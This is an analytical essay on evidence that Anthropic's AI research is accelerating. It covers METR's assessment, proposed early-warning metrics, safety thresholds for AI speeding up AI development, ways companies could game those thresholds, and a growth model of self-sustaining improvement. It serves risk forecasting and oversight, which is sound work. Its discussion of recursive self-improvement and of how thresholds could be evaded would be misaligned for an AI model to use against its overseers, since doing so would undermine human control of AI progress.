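Anthropic tracks its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the straight line Anthropic had fitted to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of that trend. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research but did not give details.

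With only one model so far above the line, the slope ratio depended almost entirely on the choice of breakpoint. Anthropic calculated a ratio of 1.86 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with it at Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* weighed several explanations. The score might have been a fluke. Anthropic might also have been catching up, since outsiders who converted the score to Epoch AI's scale found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend. Or Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. Todd found these explanations the most plausible.

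Todd doubted that AI had sped up the research enough. A labour uplift of about 1.6, which Todd thought more realistic than the staff's estimate of four, would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. At that pace, Anthropic would have gained less than half a point more than usual in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal error. This fits the explanation that Mythos Preview did well because it was a larger model, since Opus 4.7 belongs to a series of smaller models. If a general improvement in methods had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 should have gained from it too. dprkay notes that Opus 4.7 could then have stayed on the old trend line only if Anthropic had trained it with unusually little compute.

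Opus 4.7 is much weaker evidence of whether Mythos Preview could speed up research. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, but probably not for long enough to affect Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the announcement.

### What METR measured

The next models were a better test, and METR had access to some that were not public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks between August and October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

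According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, Anthropic gave METR measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for future models. METR called this access unprecedented, but it had to ask for each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive.

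METR found that Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 29 points a year since then. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including other developers' models could understate Anthropic's recent progress.

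Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and they were less sure about broader ones. They also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 points a year rather than 15, for example, its recent progress would be only 1.45 times as fast as normal.

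METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This is the best-supported part of its causal argument because METR had Anthropic's compute figures. If training compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, that growth can't explain why the slope nearly doubled.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has since said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that many used far fewer. But a company could increase its training compute ninefold, from 10²⁵ operations to 9 × 10²⁵, and still stay below 10²⁶, so METR's comparison of growth rates is much stronger evidence.

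### Public models and internal models

The results from Anthropic's public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a valid reading but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

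A few more months of data make it much easier to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace. Suppose a model jumps above a trend of 15 points a year. Two months later, the best model should have gained another 2.5 points if the old pace has resumed, or 4.8 points if the pace is now 29 points a year. Errors of a few points could easily hide that difference. After six months, the expected gains are 7.5 and 14.5 points, so errors of that size are much less likely to hide the difference.

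However, the internal models add less information than their number suggests. dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, and took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, which would not be independent signs of faster progress.

A chart also has to use the same kind of date for every model. Suppose a company improves steadily by 15 points a year and releases each model three months after finishing it. If the chart dates the older models by release but the newest by completion, the newest will appear about 3.75 points above the trend. Measured over one year, the apparent rate would be nearly 19 points a year instead of 15, a false speed-up of 1.25 times. That is a serious error, but it could not produce a ratio of 1.9 by itself.

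The data are also consistent with both a jump and a faster pace. When dprkay assumed that Mythos Preview took ten weeks to start helping researchers, the slope after the jump was 1.69 times the slope before it. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. If so, the pace has risen more than once, as we would expect if the speed-up were compounding, but there are too few models to establish that.

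A newer internal model seems to be on the faster trend. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that it scored 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. A reply to the post puts the gain over Anthropic's best internal model of September at 4.5 points in about two months, or 27 points a year. This counts against the speed-up being a single jump at Mythos Preview. It also counts against Anthropic simply catching up, because its progress should then have slowed after it took the lead.

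### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

To estimate AI's share, METR had to compare Anthropic's progress with how fast Anthropic would have been improving in October 2026 if it could not use AI, which nobody can observe. Park explains that METR distinguishes this counterfactual rate from the historical growth rate and the current rate in October.

METR uses invented numbers to show the difference between the total speed-up and the part caused by AI. Suppose a measure of progress used to double every year, now grows ninefold every year, and would now triple every year without AI. Progress is then ln 9 / ln 2, or about 3.2, times as fast as before. But it is only ln 9 / ln 3, or 2, times as fast as it would be without AI, so something else explains the rest of the speed-up.

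METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and has not published a calculation for the number. The public part of its argument is that training compute did not grow faster, while there was evidence from Anthropic's data and staff that AI was helping more. METR also cared less about the size of the labour uplift than about whether it was growing faster, since a constant uplift can't sustain a faster pace for long.

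METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, interprets the report to mean that a mix of causes started the speed-up and that AI is now most of the reason it continues.

The researchers interviewed gave different explanations for the speed-up. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". So if AI caused most of the speed-up, it must have done so mainly by making people more productive.

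Such an effect is at least more plausible than it was in spring. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would now take perhaps a tenfold labour uplift, and Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. If they overestimate by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the real uplift would be 8. That would still be close to Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain.

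If METR's guess is right, AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but only about 39% of the progress itself. The index now rises by 29 points a year instead of 15, an acceleration of 14 points a year. AI would account for 11.2 of those points, so the index would still rise by 17.8 points a year without AI.

AI's share of the past year's gains would be even smaller, because its influence grew over time. Suppose the index rose at 29 points a year throughout, while AI's share of the extra progress climbed steadily from zero in October 2025 to 80% in October 2026. AI would then have contributed, on average, 40% of the 14 extra points, or 5.6 of the year's 29 points.

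A forecaster who wants to know how much AI speeds up research should divide the current pace by the pace without AI. If *R* is the acceleration compared with the past and *s* is AI's share of it, the speed-up from AI is

*R* / (*R* − *s*(*R* − 1)).

| Acceleration compared with the past | AI's share 20% | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
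| 2.8 | 1.15 | 1.47 | 2.06 |

With METR's rounder figures, an acceleration of 2 with 80% of it due to AI, the formula gives a speed-up from AI of 1.67. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also estimate that the report implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. The table shows how much the result depends on both of METR's numbers. If the acceleration is 1.4 and half of it is due to AI, AI makes progress only 17% faster.

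The share is also hard to interpret when causes reinforce each other. Suppose a new training method alone would raise the pace from 1 to 1.3, AI alone would raise it to 1.4, and together they raise it to 2. Taking AI away would remove 70% of the acceleration and taking the method away would remove 60%, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Other causes can therefore have a share above 20% even if AI's share is 80%, and finding that a new method mattered a great deal wouldn't by itself refute METR.

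### Reinforcement learning arriving late

If coding agents didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, the best explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models and nobody credited to coding agents. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

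METR's account is partly compatible with this, because METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered in 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find. The dispute is over what is keeping the pace high now. Reinforcement learning is a sufficient explanation if it permanently raised the rate of improvement, but if its gains would have faded by now, something else must have replaced them, and AI is a natural candidate.

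Data from other companies can help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's researchers have coding agents of similar quality, so if such agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have sped up a second time. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues from OpenAI's own data that it hasn't clearly done so. OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July, and their code output had followed a similar curve, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

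This is a good reason to doubt that more code means more research, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Computing power may limit how many experiments OpenAI can run even as AI helps researchers choose better ones. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling much faster in 2026, although a backlog of human research could explain that. Google DeepMind's steady index fits nostalgebraist's explanation better, unless AI helps Anthropic more than it helps Google DeepMind.

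Pretraining loss could help separate the two explanations at Anthropic because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that the November internal model had a substantially lower loss as well as a higher index score, so reinforcement learning can't explain all of the model's improvement. But a larger training run or better human research could also lower the loss, so this is not direct evidence that AI was the cause.

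### Redactions, ties to Anthropic and timing

Critics have questioned whether METR's assessment deserves much weight. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public received METR's conclusion without the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the information METR had found most useful, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it could help other developers move faster.

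METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what it had to leave out. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the cause. The redactions also removed at least one explanation other than AI, so outsiders can't assume everything hidden supports METR's conclusion or check how METR weighed the alternatives.

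In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) says that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic commissioned the report. He also doubts that progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to the other abilities AI research requires, a concern METR shares.

"Commissioned" may suggest a closer financial relationship than there was. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, which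 gives it a reason to soften its criticism even though it isn't paid.

The report came out about two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when investors would be attracted to a company that was improving twice as fast as before. However, METR had sent Anthropic its full report on 22 October, after work that began in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was also less convenient for the company, because it said that models from July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

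METR also had not expected such a large acceleration, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation. A sincere evaluator can still be misled, though, when the company chooses what to provide.

These objections weaken the 80% figure much more than the case for a speed-up. As nostalgebraist points out, Anthropic's faster slope is visible in Epoch AI's public index, so a forecaster can see it without trusting METR or Anthropic. Outsiders can't check AI's share from public data. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, and a second evaluator with the same access but no ties to METR could also check the reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

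## Early-warning metrics and thresholds

METR needed eleven weeks and a lot of confidential data to judge how fast Anthropic was improving its models. An early-warning system would have to make this judgment routinely, and early enough for someone to act. It would need metrics that companies can track monthly and thresholds at which they commit to a response.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation GovAI, proposes fourteen metrics. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from data about the organisation, such as its spending. Six mainly show whether people still have enough oversight of AI's work, for example by tracking the defects in it and the actions AI may take without approval. Two more, research tests for AI and staff estimates of productivity, provide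 the same kind of evidence as TasteVal and Anthropic's poll. The other six are relevant to the pace of AI research.

### Six metrics of pace

Compute efficiency, measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed score, comes closest to measuring the pace of research itself. It doesn't show what caused a gain or how good the best models are. A company could keep finding ways to score 50% on a test with less compute while its best score stayed at 75%. Training scale can also distort the result. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the measured gain from the same invention was about four times as large with 30 times the compute.

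Comparison trials give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone does as well as the mixed teams, people no longer add anything on those tasks, and the company can expand that work without hiring. But the human participants differ between trials, so AI's lead over them can shrink even when AI improves. For example, if AI's score rises from 50 to 60 while a stronger group of recruits raises the human score from 40 to 55, AI's lead falls from 10 points to 5. The results also depend on the tasks, because long, vague projects favour mixed teams and well-defined ones favour AI alone.

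Time-tracking software could show how researchers spend their days, with an AI model sorting their screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's output. A shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. The data would also help show how easily code substitutes for other work, one of the unknowns in Kwa's estimate of labour uplift. But the software misses thinking people do away from their screens, and their time can also shift because the company changes its priorities.

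A falling number of researchers might mean that AI is replacing them, and outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn. But this signal may come very late, because while people still do some essential part of the work, AI makes each of them more valuable, so a company may want to hire more. Headcount can also fall because a company runs short of money.

Companies already keep detailed records of how they use their compute. If AI is doing more of the research, a growing share should go to internal inference, for the company's own staff and agents. Comparing this with the compute that serves customers helps to separate automation from ordinary growth. However, the internal share can also fall when automation hasn't. If agents use 15% of a company's compute and engineers then make the models need a third as much compute to run, the agents could do the same work with 5%.

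Capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes on compute. It is easy to calculate from a company's accounts, but it can be misread. A company that spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on all other R&D costs, including salaries, has a capital share of 75%. If it triples its compute spending to pay for a bigger training run, the share rises to 90%, even if people still do all the research.

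Many of these metrics lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, and they may barely change when the pace of progress changes most. By Amdahl's law, work goes ten times faster if AI does 90% of it instantly and a hundred times faster if AI does 99%, yet AI's share has risen by only nine percentage points.

### Comparing the thresholds

Thresholds for acceleration use several different units and baselines, so their headline numbers are not comparable.

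Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, sets its danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means gains from better methods and data, without more training compute. A company that used to halve the compute it needed every 12 months would then halve it every four, an eightfold gain in a year. Forethought thinks this would probably take AI that can automate more than three-quarters of AI R&D tasks. It sets a warning level at twice the 2020–23 pace, where it recommends that the company pause development unless it has strong protections, such as security that can stop a government from stealing its models.

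METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, used effective compute, which also counts bigger training runs. The survey defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. No single benchmark covers such a wide range of models, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models are equally good.

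In March 2025 Anthropic gave "dramatic acceleration" its own threshold, separate from the one for when AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing risks from its models, took effect on 8 July. Cotra summarises the current threshold as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

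Chan and colleagues (March 2026) quote OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is defined in terms of labour. A model meets it if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. They describe Google DeepMind's framework as recommending high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. How early that gives a warning depends on how much acceleration counts as significant.

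An example shows how to compare the numerical thresholds on one scale. Suppose better software and more training compute each double a company's effective compute once a year, for two doublings in total. If AI triples the pace of software progress and training compute grows as before, effective compute will double four times a year, three from software and one from compute, so overall progress will be only twice as fast.

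| Threshold | What has to speed up | Baseline | Software speed-up in the example | Overall speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" level | Researchers' labour | 2024 | up to 1.4 | up to 1.2 |
| Forethought's warning | Software progress | 2020–23 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Forethought's danger level | Software progress | 2020–23 | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic's dramatic acceleration | Overall capability | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | 3 | 2 |
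| METR's pilot | Effective compute | 2018–24 | 5 | 3 |

The OpenAI row assumes that the assistant doubles each researcher's labour. This is generous, because two people rarely get twice as much done as one. The row also uses Cotra's simple model, in which the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour.

In this example, Forethought's 3 and Anthropic's 2 are the same speed, and METR's 3 is much faster than either. METR's definition is the only one a company could meet just by buying chips more quickly.

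The baseline matters as much as the unit. Epoch AI found that its index rose 90% faster after April 2024, when AI still did little AI research. If software progress sped up by the same proportion, a company's progress would already be 1.9 times Forethought's 2020–23 baseline without much help from AI. Forethought therefore requires that AI is plausibly the cause of the speed-up. If it isn't, Forethought still wants the company to pause temporarily while it investigates.

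Anthropic's baseline avoids counting the earlier speed-up, but its exact wording can determine whether a company crosses the threshold. Chan and colleagues quote version 3 of Anthropic's policy as describing AI that compresses "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Suppose an index rose by an average of 10 points a year over that period, but by 15 a year in the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped much. The threshold would be 20 points a year if it were double the average, and 30 if it were double the fastest rate. A company improving by 29 points a year would exceed the first threshold by 9 points and miss the second by 1.

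### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic applied its threshold to a borderline case in a risk report published in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate R&D. Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

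METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

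In its November review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the models become dangerous.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any realistic error in the estimate. If the 1.97 was as uncertain as METR's later estimate for Anthropic's index, its 95% confidence interval ran from about 1.4 to 2.7, and there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance somewhat. "Not yet" was a defensible best guess, but the public could not tell from it how close the call was.

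The public statement could also refer to a different quantity from the threshold. The threshold compares current progress with past progress, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described the statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI. A company can therefore reach the threshold while AI is still well short of doubling its pace.

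Cotra reports that by early November, Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

Only repeated measurements with the same method can show whether the speed-up is growing. The estimates published that autumn could easily have misled readers into seeing a trend that wasn't there. Mowshowitz lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, about 1.7 in the documentation for a later model, and METR's 1.9 in November. Read as a series, these numbers suggest a speed-up that doubles about every four months. But the 1.5 was only a lower limit, and the private August report already contained an indicator at 1.97.

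### How much time a warning gives

Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research, and its speed-up keeps doubling every six months. The time until the speed-up reaches 3 is

6 × log₂(3/2) ≈ 3.5 months.

| Speed-up doubles every | Months from 2 to 3 | Months from 1.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3 |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 6 |
| 12 months | 7.0 | 12 |
| 24 months | 14.0 | 24 |

Measuring a new slope takes longer than 3.5 months. Suppose a speed-up of 2 corresponds to 30 index points a year and a speed-up of 3 to 45. Suppose also that the company scores a new model every two months, with a standard error of 2 points, about the same as for GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index. After four months it has three scores, and the 95% margin of error on the slope is ±17 points a year, which is larger than the 15-point difference it needs to detect. After six months it has four scores and the margin falls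 to about ±11 points, but at this rate of growth the speed-up would already have reached 4.

Outside review also takes time. METR published its judgement of the 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later, which is slightly longer than the 3.5 months in the example.

Forethought's main warning adds a further delay because it requires three years' worth of software progress within 18 months. Suppose AI starts to speed up software progress today, and the speed-up doubles every six months from 1x. It passes the danger level of 3x after 9.5 months. But the past 18 months still include slow months from before AI helped, so the company doesn't meet the condition until about month 13, almost four months later, when the speed-up is already 4.6x.

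Forethought chose the long period so that a few lucky months wouldn't trigger the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, Forethought accepts a shorter test of one year's progress in six months. In the example, the company would pass this test at a speed-up of 2.8, about three weeks before reaching 3. Forethought also suggests measuring progress every two months, so the company could go from 2.8 to 3 between measurements. If the speed-up doubled only every two years, the 18-month test would give about five months' warning.

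A company could set the warning lower. If the speed-up doubles every six months, the company would have to act at 3 / 2^(8/6), or about 1.2, to get eight months' notice before a speed-up of 3. But reasonable analyses of Anthropic's index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so a warning at 1.2 would often be a false alarm. This might be acceptable if the first response were limited, such as more frequent measurement or an outside review, and the company paused only on stronger evidence.

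The alternative is to use indicators that change before the pace does. METR (2026) recommended reporting more of these in May, when it found the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report inadequate. Anthropic's current threshold is also partly forward-looking, since it covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. Outsiders would find an expected doubling harder to check than an observed one.

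Forethought adds a test of what AI can do alone because its main warning would fail if research accelerated suddenly. For example, a company might give a model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model that fails more than half of them can't greatly speed up research. The test only has to rule out a large speed-up, not measure it. Anthropic's experience weakens this argument, though, because AI seems to have helped there mainly by making people more productive, which a model could do even if it failed most of the ten tasks.

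### Gaming and secrecy

A company has a reason to stay below any threshold that would oblige it to pause or spend heavily on security. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much research they have automated because they fear government intervention. A company could do this without falsifying anything, by picking its fastest earlier period as the baseline, crediting human researchers with the gains, or counting research agents' compute as a product expense. A company that wants to impress investors could make the opposite choices.

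Some companies do disclose unwelcome facts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was sceptical of the company's risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic was volunteering alarming information. The company may become less willing to do so if disclosure can force it to stop work.

Basing the threshold on a probability would make it less tempting to argue over borderline cases. A company could commit to act once there is a 25% chance that its true acceleration is above 2. With uncertainty like that in METR's assessment, it would have to act at an estimate of about 1.8, and nobody would need to argue about whether 1.97 counts as 2. Someone outside the company should decide how uncertain the estimate is, because the company could otherwise avoid the threshold by overstating the estimate's precision.

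Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. For example, figures on compute use reveal a company's resources and strategy to its rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. But industry totals can hide a speed-up at one company, which is what a forecaster is looking for. If one of four companies doubles its pace and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 25%. Governments would therefore need each company's figures, even if they published only the average.

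Confidential figures also need checking. Outside organisations could run the surveys and collect the data in the same way at every company, which would make the results easier to compare and harder to manipulate. The public would still have to trust whoever saw the figures. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

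California already requires large AI developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These descriptions are useful, but forecasters can't tell from them whether research has sped up.

### What to track

People may still disagree even when the figures are accurate, as Toner and colleagues warned in their workshop report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

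METR's pilot gives some reason to think that the right data would help forecasters agree. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute before 2029. Their median answers were 20% and 8%. Both groups then answered again, supposing that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups.

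Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the forecasting experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. METR calls these results only suggestive because the groups were small. People may also react differently to real evidence than they predict.

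Headcount and capital share are easy to collect but too slow or too ambiguous to serve as warnings. A short list of better indicators would be:

- The compute a company needs to match a fixed set of earlier results, measured every two months. This separates better methods from bigger training runs.
- Scores for the company's best internal model, dated from when most employees could use it. A model can start to speed up research on that date, which may be months before its release, and some models never come out at all.
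- The success rate of AI on new, month-long research questions, compared with that of skilled people given the same time. This could rise before overall progress does, and METR's pilot suggests that it would bring forecasters closer together.
- The compute that goes to AI agents and to experiments, reported in confidence. Agents' compute shows whether AI labour is growing, and experimental compute shows whether the company can test the extra ideas.
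- A forecast of each new model's score at the old pace, which the company gives to an outside evaluator before training ends. The company then can't choose a more convenient baseline once it knows the result.
- Short trials in which randomly chosen teams go without the newest model for a few weeks. These would cost much less than taking away all AI for months, and they would give direct evidence of how much the newest model helps.

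## From indicators to a takeoff forecast

An eightfold rise in code, a fourfold labour uplift and an index that climbs twice as fast are different quantities, and none is yet a takeoff forecast. To convert one into another, a forecaster needs a model of how research turns into capability. The usual model comes from growth economics. Its calculations are short, but the results depend on weights that nobody has measured well.

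### The growth model

Effective compute is software efficiency, *A*, multiplied by training compute, *T*, so their growth rates add up:

pace of progress = *g*_A + *g*_T.

Here *g*_A and *g*_T are the growth rates of software efficiency and training compute, in doublings per year. Davidson guessed in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that efficiency grows threefold a year in pretraining and tenfold for all software combined, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold. Software's share of progress is about 42% if the pretraining figure is right, or 60% if the combined figure is.

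Software improves because people and AI systems do research on it:

*g*_A = *k* × *L*^*w* × *E*^(1−*w*) / *A*^*h*.

- *L* is research labour, or the work of the human researchers multiplied by their labour uplift.
- *E* is the computing power available for experiments.
- *w* is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If *w* is one half, four times the labour has the same effect as twice the labour and twice the compute.
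- *h* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *h* is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth that the same research produces.
- *k* is a constant that sets the units.

Research effort is *L*^*w* × *E*^(1−*w*), the same Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa used to combine code with other work. When software improves at a steady rate, the return to research, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, and it equals 1/*h*.

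### When feedback sustains itself

Forethought explains the feedback with a toy example in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit within eight months.

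The threshold between acceleration and a fizzle is *r* = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. Forethought cites Epoch AI's central estimates of *r*, which are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both outcomes. Progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves 32-fold in about 300 days.

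AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. Feedback sustains itself, with human labour and computing power held fixed, if

*r* × *m* × *n* > 1.

Here *m* is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *n* is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues set *n* at 6.5. They set *r* at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With these values, the condition requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

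To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. If the uplift rose over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff poll, it rose by 9% per point. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but is probably strengthening.

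The strength of the loop is *r* × *m* × *n*, which is 0.56 with their numbers. But the poll asked about people's own output, which is closer to labour than to all research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, quadrupling it only doubles research effort, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.28.

A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. If its strength is 0.5, each doubling that comes from outside the loop, for example from more chips, eventually brings another half a doubling through better AI researchers, which brings another quarter, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 doublings. In general, a loop of constant strength *s* below 1 multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *s*), and the pace then stays at that level. A loop at half the critical strength would therefore double the pace in the long run. The one-off hypothesis corresponds to a loop whose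 strength stays below 1, and the compounding hypothesis to one whose strength reaches 1 or more.

The strength can also rise above 1 and fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of its original level, a gain of 1.8 times. Further improvements to that process can never raise the total gain above twofold.

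### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

Let *p* be software's share of progress before AI helped, and *U* the labour uplift. If computing power keeps growing as before, overall progress becomes

*p* × *U*^*w* + (1 − *p*)

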